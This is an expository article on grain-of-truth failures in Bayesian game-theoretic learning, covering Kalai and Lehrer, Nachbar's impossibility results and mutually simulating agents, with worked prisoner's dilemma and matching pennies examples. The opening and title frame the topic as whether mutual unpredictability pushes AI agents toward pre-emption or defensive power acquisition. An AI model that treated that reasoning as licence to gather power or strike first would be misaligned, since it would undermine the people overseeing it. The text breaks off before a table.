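# Grain-of-truth failures between agents that model each other, and whether they lead to defensive power-seeking or cooperation

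## Agents that must predict each other: the basic concepts

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. It can learn to predict another agent if it initially gave some positive probability, however small, to the strategy that agent actually uses. That positive probability is its *grain of truth*. The term comes from game theory, where *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that players whose beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen come to forecast the play of a repeated game accurately. A grain-of-truth failure occurs when the other agent follows a strategy to which the learner gave zero probability.

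The condition is fairly easy to meet against a much simpler opponent, since the stronger agent can list everything the weaker one might do. It is harder to meet when the two are equally capable. Each agent picks the action that is best for itself given its forecast of what the other will do, but the other's action depends on its own forecast of the first agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, places this circular dependency at the core of the grain-of-truth problem.

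An agent with no hypothesis that fits the other agent's behavior might gather resources to be safe, or attack before the other side can (*pre-emption*). It might also keep cooperating, because that still looks like the better option. Which of these it does depends on other features of the situation, not just on the failure itself.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. The narrower term *defensive power acquisition* refers to an agent gathering resources or control to be safe from other agents. The agent would have less reason to do this if it could trust or predict them.

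### Strategies and equilibria

A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, after every history it could have seen. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and note that reinforcement learning researchers call it a *policy*. Two examples are "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, under which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Because a strategy also covers histories that never occur, two different strategies can produce identical behaviour, as these two do until the other player defects.

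A *best response* is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected payoff given what the others do, or what it believes they do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so.

Rational agents are not necessarily in equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who has seen an opponent usually choose rock. The natural reply is paper, whereas in equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time. Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, separate two requirements of equilibrium, that each player correctly predicts the others' strategies and that each chooses optimally given that prediction. An agent can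 meet the second requirement while its predictions are wrong, so choosing optimally does not guarantee that it ends up in an equilibrium.

### Two games

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
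| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A player who faces the game once therefore has no use for a forecast of the other's move, since it would defect whatever the forecast was.

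In *matching pennies*, by contrast, a player's best move depends entirely on their forecast of the other player's move. Each player turns a penny to heads or tails. A wins if the two coins match, and B wins if they differ.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would always have won by turning its coin the other way. The only equilibrium of the single game has both players choosing heads with probability one half. Foster and Young use this game to explain what it means to predict an opponent. At the equilibrium, neither player can tell which face the other will show, but each can predict the other's strategy exactly, because the strategy is the pair of probabilities. In this sense, a player fails to predict its opponent if it believes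 the opponent will toss a coin when the opponent is certain to play tails, but not if it merely guesses a coin toss wrong.

### Repetition and discounting

In a *repeated game* the same players play the same game round after round. In the simplest version they also see all the earlier moves. Most of what follows concerns games without a fixed last round, and there an agent needs some way to weigh a payoff now against payoffs later. The usual device is a *discount factor* δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If a player receives u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in successive rounds, Foster and Young write its total payoff as

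U = (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) turns the sum into a weighted average, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3. A player with δ = 0 cares only about the current round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash remarked in the early 1950s that one can equally well read discounting as a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. A δ of 0.9 then corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of the game ending after each round.

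In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike the single game, an agent's best move depends on which opponent it believes it has and how much it cares about the future. Suppose the opponent plays *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Always cooperating with it is worth 3. Defecting at once brings 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.4. Against an opponent that always defects, however, each act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff.

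### Learning from a prior

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses before it observes anything. The strategies or environments that get positive probability form its *hypothesis class*. To update by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

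Consider an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that allows for three kinds of opponent.

| Hypothesis about the opponent | Prior | After it cooperates | After it then defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin each round | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1 |

When the opponent cooperates in round one, the three products are 0.50 × 1, 0.30 × 0 and 0.20 × ½, which sum to 0.60. Dividing each product by that sum gives the third column. The agent now puts the chance of cooperation in round two at about 92 per cent. The opponent then defects, which also rules out unconditional cooperation and leaves only the coin-tosser.

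If the opponent really does toss a coin, the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the truth. This limits how much the agent can lose through its early mistakes. The coin-tossing hypothesis makes up a fifth of the agent's beliefs, so the agent gives any sequence of moves at least 0.20 times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. Suppose each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual move. The agent's total score can then trail that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/0.20), or about 2.3 bits, however long the game runs. A prior weight of one in a thousand raises this limit to about 10 bits, so a small grain of truth is nearly as good as a large one, but a weight of zero gives no limit.

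Now suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which is not on the list. The agent is *misspecified*, meaning that its hypothesis class does not include the true opponent. None of its three imagined opponents reacts to what it does, so it expects defection to have no effect on later rounds, and it defects from the start. The opponent cooperates in round one, then copies the agent's defection in every later round. After round two, the agent has seen one cooperation followed by one defection, the same history as in the table, and is certain that it faces a coin-tosser. It expects to earn an average of 3 a round from then on (half the time 5, half the time 1), but it earns 1. No later evidence can change its belief, because every other hypothesis already has probability zero.

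*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares an agent's hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts in varying degrees. Even under misspecification, Bayes' rule ensures that the agent predicts almost as well as each of these experts. This guarantee is only relative, so it is of little help to the agent facing tit-for-tat, whose best remaining expert keeps giving even odds on an opponent that always defects. The survey also notes that, without realizability, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever and its probabilities may not match actual frequencies.

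### Why another agent is not like the weather

A longer list of hypotheses would have helped the agent that met tit-for-tat. Adding hypotheses is a sensible general remedy for a learner studying coins or rainfall, because what it studies does not change in response to its learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff from which rocks fall, and one has cobras on it. After watching for a while, the traveller might estimate the danger at 10 per cent for the rocks and 20 per cent for the cobras, and those figures do not depend on the traveller's plans.

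In the next version of the example, the same traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer waits on the far side at a bridge of her choice. She will expect him at the safe bridge, which gives him a reason to risk the rocks. She can follow that reasoning too, which gives him a reason to risk the cobras instead, and the reasoning continues in a circle. The fugitive can't find out how dangerous the safe bridge is before he chooses, because the danger depends on what she expects him to do.

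Foster and Young show the same thing happening to a learner in matching pennies. Over ten rounds, B has alternated tails and heads, ending on heads. A predicts tails for the eleventh round and plays tails to match. If B is also good at prediction, she foresees this and plays heads. A's forecast was reasonable given the record, but acting on it made it false. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong.

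The disturbance need not be hostile. If B also wanted the coins to match, A's evident intention to play tails would give B a reason to play tails, which would help make the forecast true.

### Representing, learning and acting

Discussions of grain-of-truth failure often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Can the agent *represent* the other, in the sense that the other's actual strategy lies in its hypothesis class? For a learner facing nature, Demski and Garrabrant note, realizability may be an unrealistic assumption but one can usually make it without contradiction. Among agents that model each other the assumption can itself be inconsistent. (If each tries to predict the other by running a full simulation of it, for example, neither simulation ever finishes.)

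By Foster and Young's criterion, an agent *learns to predict* the other if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the true ones goes to zero in almost every course of play. This allows occasional bad forecasts as long as they become rare. An agent can meet the criterion even if the other's strategy is missing from its list. For example, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 might have a different list, with grim trigger and "always defects" at probability one half each. Its expected payoff is 1.95 if it opens with cooperation and then adapts, compared with 1.2 if it opens with defection, so it cooperates. The opponent again plays tit-for-tat, which is again not on the list. The opponent cooperates in response, so the learner concludes that it faces grim trigger, and all its forecasts are right from the second round onward. The learner is wrong only about what the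 opponent would do after a defection, and neither player ever defects.

Most existing proofs that a Bayesian agent acts well assume realizability, so they do not show how an agent should act when it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant point out this assumption for AIXI, an idealised learner whose hypotheses cover every computable environment. Even a grain of truth does not always ensure that an agent acts well. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) consider agents that must learn the rules of their environment as well as each other's strategies. If one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, such an agent may avoid the risky action forever and never find out that it was the best one.

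In some games, though, poor prediction does little harm. A player of matching pennies that has no idea what its opponent will do can toss a fair coin and win half the rounds on average against anyone. Poor prediction matters more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it can lead to either defection or cooperation. Both learners described above played against tit-for-tat, which neither had included among its possible opponents. The learner that considered only opponents that never react settled into mutual defection and earned 1 a round, while the one that thought it might be facing grim trigger earned 3 a round.

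## How a grain of truth lets rational players learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies even when all the players are learning about each other at the same time. Once their forecasts are accurate, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a game that the same players repeat forever, discounting later payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs, but it need not know the others' payoffs or believe that the others are rational. Every player sees every earlier move, a condition called *perfect monitoring*. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. This best response accounts for the whole future, so a player may give up some payoff now to influence what the others do later, or to find out what they would do.

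The theorem also assumes that the players choose independently and believe that the others do too. In a three-player game, A cannot suspect B and C of coordinating their moves. A player also does not treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which restates the theorem, calls such agents *decoupled*. The theorem does not cover an agent that reasons "the other player is built like me, so if I cooperate it probably will too".

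The remaining assumption is *absolute continuity*, which requires that any event with positive probability under the strategies actually in use also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this as agreement on what events are possible. These include events that cover infinitely many rounds, such as "both players cooperate forever". A grain of truth ensures absolute continuity, because a player that gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior weight w gives every event at least w times its true probability.

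### A limit on total error

The limit of 2.3 bits for the learner facing a coin-tosser is one case of a general bound. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives the argument for any Bayesian predictor with a grain of truth. Let x be any possible record of the first n rounds. Write μ(x) for its true probability and ξ(x) for the probability the learner gives it. The true strategies make up a share w of the learner's beliefs, so

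ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w).

This holds for every record, so it also holds for the average over all records, weighted by their true probabilities. That average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the learner's beliefs from the truth, a standard measure of forecasting error that is zero only when the two agree. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its successive rounds, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per round. If dₜ is the divergence of the learner's forecast for round t, then

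E[d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ] ≤ ln(1/w).

With w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the total expected error over a game of any length is at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats (a nat is like a bit but uses the natural logarithm). In a game with two moves, a forecast probability that is off by 0.1 has a divergence of at least 0.02 nats. The learner is therefore off by 0.1 or more in at most 693 rounds on average, and by 0.5 or more in at most 28.

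For an opponent that never randomises, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a shorter argument. The product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the opponent's actual moves never falls below w. Each time the learner gives the actual move a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so with w = 2⁻²⁰ this can happen in at most 20 rounds.

When the opponent randomises, an unlucky game can produce much more error than average. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives an example with two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. Suppose the learner gives each a weight of one half and the coin is fair. The total expected error is at most 0.69 nats. But about once in a thousand games, the coin starts with ten heads in a row. The learner becomes almost certain that tails will never come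 up, and its total error exceeds 12 nats.

### Weaker conditions

A player's beliefs can satisfy absolute continuity without giving the exact truth any weight. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin every round, and the player is certain that the chance of heads in round n is ½ + 1/(4n), which is 75 per cent in round 1 and 52.5 per cent in round 10. The player gives the opponent's actual strategy no weight, but the gap closes so fast that the player still gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under that strategy. The player's total expected error is only 0.23 nats. Hutter shows more generally that if a learner gives weight w to a hypothesis whose own total expected error is at most c, the learner's total is at most ln(1/w) + c, even if it gives the truth no weight.

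David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity makes forecasts accurate eventually, even when there is no limit on total error. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents their theorem as a result about two observers who start with different priors and watch the same data. In a game, one observer is a player and the other is someone who knows every strategy in use. If absolute continuity holds, then with probability one the gap between their forecasts shrinks to zero, both for the next round and for events arbitrarily far ahead. The player's beliefs are then said to *merge* with the truth.

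(The terms vary between authors. Wyeth and colleagues require only absolute continuity of beliefs in what they call the grain of truth property, and they call it "strong" when the truth has positive prior weight.)

Players can forecast well enough to coordinate even when absolute continuity fails. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 1995) gives an example, slightly simplified here. Two players repeatedly choose left or right. Each gets 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Each believes that the other chooses left with some fixed probability, and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In round one, each puts the chance that the other chooses left at one half. Left is the better choice whenever that chance is above a third, so both choose it. The forecast then rises to two thirds, three quarters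 and so on, and both players choose left forever.

That is a Nash equilibrium from the first round. Yet each player gave "the other chooses left forever" a probability of zero, because the product ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … tends to zero. After 99 rounds, a player is 99 per cent sure that the other will choose left in the next round, but only 50 per cent sure that the other will choose left in all of the next hundred. Its total error grows without limit, but so slowly that it is still below 14 nats after a million rounds.

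The beliefs in this example merge only *weakly*, meaning that forecasts become accurate for any fixed number of rounds ahead but not for the unlimited future. Sandroni shows that full merging requires absolute continuity, while weak merging is enough to bring play close to a Nash equilibrium over any fixed number of rounds. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relax the requirement further with *almost weak merging*, which allows short-range forecasts to be wrong in some rounds as long as those rounds become rare. Foster and Young's criterion for learning to predict also allows rare errors, because it averages the error over time.

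### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

Once the players' beliefs have merged with the truth, each player best responds to nearly correct beliefs about everything that will actually happen. This is a *subjective equilibrium*, also called a self-confirming equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's companion paper, *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1991), points out that further evidence can then only reinforce the players' beliefs.

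A subjective equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a player can be wrong about how the others would react to a move it never makes. But under perfect monitoring its *play* (the moves the players actually make) is close to the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium. If two players' forecasts are exactly right along the course the game will follow, we can alter B's strategy so that B responds to any departure by A from that course as A believed it would. We can alter A's strategy in the same way to match B's beliefs, leaving both players' behaviour on the course unchanged. Each player had already judged every departure unprofitable on those beliefs, and now the beliefs are true, so the altered strategies are a Nash equilibrium that produces the same moves as the original ones. The argument needs perfect monitoring because B cannot respond to a departure it doesn't see. If the forecasts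 are only nearly right, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, notes that play may resemble one ε-equilibrium in some periods and a different one in others. He also showed that play need not eventually resemble that of an exact equilibrium, which answered a question Kalai and Lehrer had left open. In his six-player game, four players slightly overestimate the chance that a fifth will make a certain move. An error of one in a million in that belief accompanies a shift of about one in a hundred in how the four mix their own moves. The errors shrink fast enough for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but the shifts shrink so slowly that the full record of play always differs detectably from that of any exact equilibrium. Levy describes the payoffs as highly unusual and leaves open whether the same can happen with two players. Over a fixed number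 of rounds, play does come close to an exact equilibrium, so the counterexample matters little for agents that look only a limited distance ahead.

The grain of truth arises naturally in one class of games. Suppose bidders in a series of auctions don't know how much the others value the goods, but know which valuations are possible and what a bidder with each valuation would do. Each bidder then assigns positive probability to the others' actual strategies. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that such players eventually play as if they knew each other's payoffs. This result assumes that the players are in equilibrium from the start, so it doesn't explain how they come to know what a rival with given payoffs would do.

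### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer's example does not assume an equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates before round t and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection earlier if anyone defects. So g₁ always defects, and g∞ is the ordinary grim trigger, which never defects first.

If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies, then one of them is also its best response. Once either player has defected, the player expects its opponent to defect forever, so it does best to defect too. Before that, it only has to decide how long to keep cooperating. If each player assigns positive probability to every gₜ and to g∞, both have a grain of truth.

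What happens next depends on the priors. In the table, both players have the same prior, the payoffs are the standard ones, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first row, g∞ has a weight of one half, g₁ a quarter, g₂ an eighth, and so on. In each of the other two rows, most of the weight is on a single strategy, and the rest is spread in the same proportions as in the first row.

| Prior about the other player | Best response | Prior weight on the strategy the other uses | Play |
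|---|---|---|---|
| Half on g∞, half spread over the others | g∞ | 0.5 | Cooperation forever |
| 90% on g₁₀ | g₉ | 0.0001 | Eight rounds of cooperation, then defection forever |
| 97% on g₁ | g₁ | 0.98 | Defection forever |

In the first row, cooperating for as long as the other does is worth about 2.05 to each player, while defecting at once is worth 1.3, so both cooperate. Each round of cooperation makes them more confident that the other will never defect first, and after three rounds each is 89 per cent sure of it.

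In the second row, each player expects the other to start defecting in round 10, so its best response is to defect in round 9. They both defect in round 9, which surprises each of them. From then on they predict each other perfectly and earn 1 a round. In the third row they do so almost from the beginning.

All three pairs of players have a grain of truth, learn to predict each other and end in a Nash equilibrium, but only one pair keeps cooperating. One hopeful player is not enough to sustain cooperation. If a player with the first prior meets one with the third, the hopeful player cooperates once and gets nothing, and both defect from then on.

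Only a fairly pessimistic prior stops patient players from cooperating, though. A player that considers only g₁ and g∞ and has a discount factor of 0.9 should cooperate in the first round if it assigns g∞ a probability of more than about 6 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.6, that probability must be more than 50 per cent.

Cooperation can also last without a grain of truth. Suppose each player believes that the other has a 10 per cent chance of starting to defect in each round, and so gives g∞ no weight. Cooperating for as long as the other does is worth 1.89, against 1.36 for defecting at once, and the comparison is the same in every later round. Both therefore play g∞, which each had ruled out for the other. They cooperate forever, but their forecasts never improve, and each still expects a 10 per cent chance of defection in every round.

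The grim-trigger example works because the best response to any prior over these strategies is itself on the list. Listing every possible strategy wouldn't work because, as Wyeth and colleagues note, there are uncountably many, so no prior can give each one a positive weight. Levy reports that critics of the theorem object that it requires players to coordinate their beliefs too closely and that its condition holds only in exceptional cases. Impossibility theorems by Nachbar and by Foster and Young strengthen that objection.

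### Late learning and untried moves

Even with a grain of truth, a player may learn too late for it to help much. A player with w = 2⁻²⁰ can give its opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less in as many as 20 rounds. If these are the first 20 rounds and the discount factor is 0.9, they carry 88 per cent of the weight in the player's total payoff.

The theorem also covers only the histories that occur in play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) keeps this restriction when it applies the theorem to agents built on language models. It proves that agents reach Nash play along the path the game actually takes if they update their beliefs about each other's strategies and gradually learn to best-respond. The agents need no special training, but the proof assumes the grain of truth.

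To see what the restriction leaves out, suppose that A and B have both defected in every round so far. B's strategy is to defect in round one and then copy A's previous move, but A thinks B will defect whatever A does. B's strategy can also be a best response, if B is certain that A will always defect. A sees only defection, as it expected, so it keeps defecting and earns 1 per round. If A started to cooperate, it would get 0 in the next round and 3 in every round after that, a discounted average of 2.7 per round at a discount factor of 0.9. The theorem still holds, because the same moves would occur in a Nash equilibrium where B's strategy was to defect forever.

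A grain of truth does not necessarily get A out of mutual defection. Suppose A gives B's actual strategy a 5 per cent chance and "always defects" the other 95 per cent. Both hypotheses predict the same moves as long as A defects, so these probabilities never change. A could find out which is right by cooperating once. It would gain 1.7 if B reciprocates and lose 0.1 if B does not, so the expected loss (0.095) slightly exceeds the expected gain (0.085), and A never tries. Had A given B's actual strategy a 6 per cent chance, it would have tried, and the two would have cooperated from then on. A player can at least test cooperation for a single round at a small loss, but it cannot try a disabling first strike and then take it back.

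## Why equally capable agents fall outside each other's hypotheses

The grim-trigger example is unusual because each player's best response was one of the strategies the other player considered possible. When an agent models its opponents, the opponents it considers possible usually do not model others in the same way, so its own strategy tends to fall outside its hypothesis class. If its opponent is equally capable and reasons in the same way, each can end up outside the other's hypothesis class. Limited computing power is one cause, but the problem also affects players who can compute anything.

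### Simulating an equal

Suppose A chooses its move in matching pennies by running B's program to see what B will play, and B does the same with A's program. To run B, A has to run B's simulation of A, which contains a simulation of B, and so on without end, so neither program ever makes a move.

The programs could stop this after a fixed number of levels by assuming heads at the bottom. At depth one, A predicts heads and plays heads to match, while B predicts heads and plays tails. At depth two, each predicts the other's depth-one move, so A predicts tails and plays tails, while B predicts heads and plays tails. A's forecast is wrong at depth one and B's is wrong at depth two. Adding levels doesn't help, because each program still treats the other as one level shallower than it really is. For both forecasts to be correct, there would have to be a pair of definite moves where neither player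 could do better by changing their own, and matching pennies has no such pair.

The same shortcut does no harm when players want to be predictable. In one game from the previous section, each player gets 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If both programs assume left at the bottom, both choose left at every depth and both forecasts are right.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes the economist Ken Binmore's more general version of the problem. Each player has a decision procedure that takes a description of the other's procedure and returns a move. In matching pennies, no procedure can be a best response to every opposing procedure, because two such procedures would have to reach an equilibrium in definite moves, which the game does not have. A similar argument covers procedures that randomise. Limiting which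 procedures the players may use can sometimes solve the problem, but Nachbar notes that the limits then build in a rule for choosing among equilibria.

Running time can also exclude an equally capable opponent from an agent's hypotheses. Suppose an agent has 1,000 hypotheses about its opponent, each a program that takes one second to produce a move. Running them one after another takes about 1,000 seconds, so neither the agent nor an opponent built the same way is a one-second program. If the agent added 1,000-second programs to its list, running 1,000 of them would take more than eleven days, and the agent would again be slower than anything on the list.

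The timing argument shows that an agent cannot simulate its equals by brute force, but not that their behaviour is missing from its hypothesis class. A hypothesis class contains strategies, which specify an agent's moves but not how long they take to work out. If an agent deliberates for 1,000 seconds and then always cooperates, a one-line program can reproduce its strategy. Similarly, the Bayesian players in the grim-trigger example had beliefs about infinitely many strategies, yet some of them ended up playing plain grim trigger.

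### A strategy that defeats any forecaster

A different argument deals with behaviour directly. A forecasting rule gives, after each history, a probability that the opponent will choose left in the next round. For any such rule, Bayesian or not, Nachbar constructs an opponent that chooses left whenever this probability is one half or less, and right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round, however much computing power the forecaster has. This kind of construction is called a *diagonal argument*.

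The learner from the previous section thinks its opponent chooses left with some fixed probability and starts out considering every value equally likely. Its first forecast is one half, so the contrary opponent chooses left. The forecast rises to two thirds, so the opponent chooses right. The forecast falls back to one half, and the opponent chooses left again. The opponent alternates like this forever, but the learner grows ever more confident that it faces a fair coin. Adding "alternates" to the learner's hypotheses would fix this failure, but the new forecasting rule would have a contrary opponent of its own.

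A program can play the contrary strategy by running the forecaster and comparing its output with one half. If the forecaster is computable, so is the strategy that defeats it. Therefore, no computable forecaster can learn to predict every computable strategy. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, a Bayesian that gave every computable strategy positive weight would learn to predict all of them, so its beliefs cannot be computable.

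Optimal play against such beliefs is not computable either. Nachbar shows that if a player's beliefs give weight to every computable strategy, then in games like matching pennies no computable strategy is even close to a best response after every history that the player thinks possible. AIXI, whose hypotheses cover every computable environment, is in this position. It is not computable, so two copies of AIXI lie outside each other's hypothesis class. (Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by giving random answers to some of the questions that a contrary program would ask.)

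A player with computable beliefs can compute a near-best response by approximating its updated beliefs and planning far enough ahead that discounting makes later payoffs negligible. But its beliefs must leave out some computable strategies. The diagonal argument doesn't show that any sensible opponent would use one of the omitted strategies. The contrary opponent has to know the forecaster's rule exactly, and it may have no reason to be contrary. In the game where both players prefer left, a contrary opponent facing the learner above would choose left only every other round and earn an average of 1 when it could have earned 2.

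### The conflict between predicting and optimising

Nachbar's main theorem is about players that only want high payoffs. They may have unlimited computing power, and each best responds to its beliefs. The theorem shows that three reasonable requirements on those beliefs conflict with each other. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a more general version, and the definitions below follow it.

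Each player has a list of strategies that it thinks the other might use. The lists are *learnable* if, whenever both players use strategies from them, each player's forecasts of what the other will do in the next round become accurate, apart from increasingly rare errors.

The lists are *consistent* if each player has a best response to its own beliefs among the strategies the other player expects from it. (A near-best response is enough, as long as one exists for every degree of nearness.) Each player can then optimise without doing something its opponent has ruled out.

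The *diversity* condition requires each list to include simple variations on the strategies it contains. If one player's list contains a deterministic strategy, then for any way of translating that player's moves into the other's, the other player's list must contain a strategy that plays the translated moves in nearly every round. If a list contains a randomising strategy, it must also contain a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one would play with more than some minimum probability.

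The reasoning behind the condition is that a cautious player would not rule out a strategy no more complicated than one it accepts. A list of all strategies up to some level of complexity meets the condition if both players have the same limit. Even a list containing only "always heads" and "always tails" meets it, but one containing only "toss a fair coin" does not, because it lacks the two constant strategies.

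In matching pennies, the three requirements cannot all hold. Let s be any definite strategy that B thinks A might use. By diversity, A's list of possible strategies for B includes what Nachbar calls the *evil twin* of s, which plays tails whenever s plays heads and vice versa. If A plays s against it, A loses every round and, by learnability, comes to expect about 0 a round from s, although A could expect one half by tossing a coin. So no definite strategy that B thinks A might use is a best response to A's beliefs.

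A randomising strategy doesn't solve the problem. It is a best response only if every definite strategy it might produce is also a best response. B's list includes one of those definite strategies because the lists are diverse, and the preceding argument shows that this one isn't a best response. In the published version of the paper, Nachbar (2005) concludes that if the lists are rich and learnable, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

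Nachbar gives a small example of what can happen next. Each player in matching pennies thinks the other might always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin each round. Player A wants to match and player B wants to differ. Suppose both open with heads. Each now expects heads from the other, so A plays heads again and B plays tails. A has then seen one heads and one tails, so it concludes that B is tossing a fair coin and has no reason to change its move. If A keeps playing heads, B keeps playing tails and wins every round, while A stays certain that B is tossing a coin.

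The best response in this example is to watch the other player's first move and then settle on a reply, but neither player had listed that strategy. Adding it to the lists would make the best response more complicated again. *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article on this kind of model, describes a general case in which each player believes the other's strategy looks back at most k rounds, but a best response has to look back further than k. Each player then uses a more sophisticated strategy than the other expects.

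Having each player allow for an opponent exactly like itself can also fail to solve this problem, as Nachbar shows with a variant of the game of Chicken. Each player chooses X or Y. If both choose X they get nothing, and if both choose Y they get 1 each. If they differ, the one choosing X gets 10 and the other gets 9. Suppose A uses a deterministic strategy and faces an exact copy of itself. The two always make the same choice and never earn more than 1 each in a round, although A could secure an average of 5 by randomising. A would therefore abandon its strategy if it could learn to predict its copy. So in this game, a player that optimises with a deterministic strategy cannot have beliefs that would let it learn to predict an exact copy of itself.

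### What the theorem covers

Nachbar's theorem holds in two classes of games. In the first, no player has a *weakly dominant* action (one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does), and the three requirements conflict if players are impatient enough. In the second, each player can secure more by randomising than by committing to any single action, and the requirements conflict however patient the players are. The second class includes matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. Nachbar also shows that the conflict remains when players randomise and accept near-best responses.

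The prisoner's dilemma is in neither class. Defecting is a dominant action in the single game, and constant defection guarantees 1 a round, which no way of randomising can improve on. This is one reason the grim-trigger example could work. Its list of strategies also fails the diversity condition, because it contains no strategy that defects where grim trigger would cooperate and cooperates where grim trigger would defect.

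Players can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the requirements. If each is certain of the other's strategy, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, their beliefs are learnable and consistent but not diverse. Nachbar objects that such beliefs already contain most of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. The players have to rule out some strategies that are as simple as the ones they allow, and which ones they have to rule out depends on the game.

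Giving up consistency is not always harmful. In *fictitious play*, each player forecasts the other's next move from how often the other has made each move so far. Each player thus assumes that the other's moves have fixed probabilities, which is false if the other is also optimising. Yet in matching pennies, both players' forecasts approach one half and both play heads about half the time. According to Belief Learning, the theorem limits which Bayesian models one can build but does not settle whether play converges to an equilibrium. Nachbar likewise claims only that one cannot rule out a failure to predict, not that failure is certain or even likely.

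### Learning only what an optimising opponent would do

An evil twin wins every round of matching pennies, but in a coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice, it does as badly as its victim. If A always chooses left, the evil twin always chooses right, and both get nothing in every round. A player that cared about its payoff and could predict A would switch to left.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues on these grounds that Nachbar's learnability requirement is too strong. In his view, a player only needs to be able to learn the play that results when both players are optimising, or nearly so, rather than every combination of strategies on the lists. Norman proves that if beliefs are consistent and meet this weaker requirement, play comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

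The weaker requirement makes a large difference in some games and none in others. The table shows what a player can get in one round of each of four games. The last column assumes the other player knows the first player's action and responds in its own interest.

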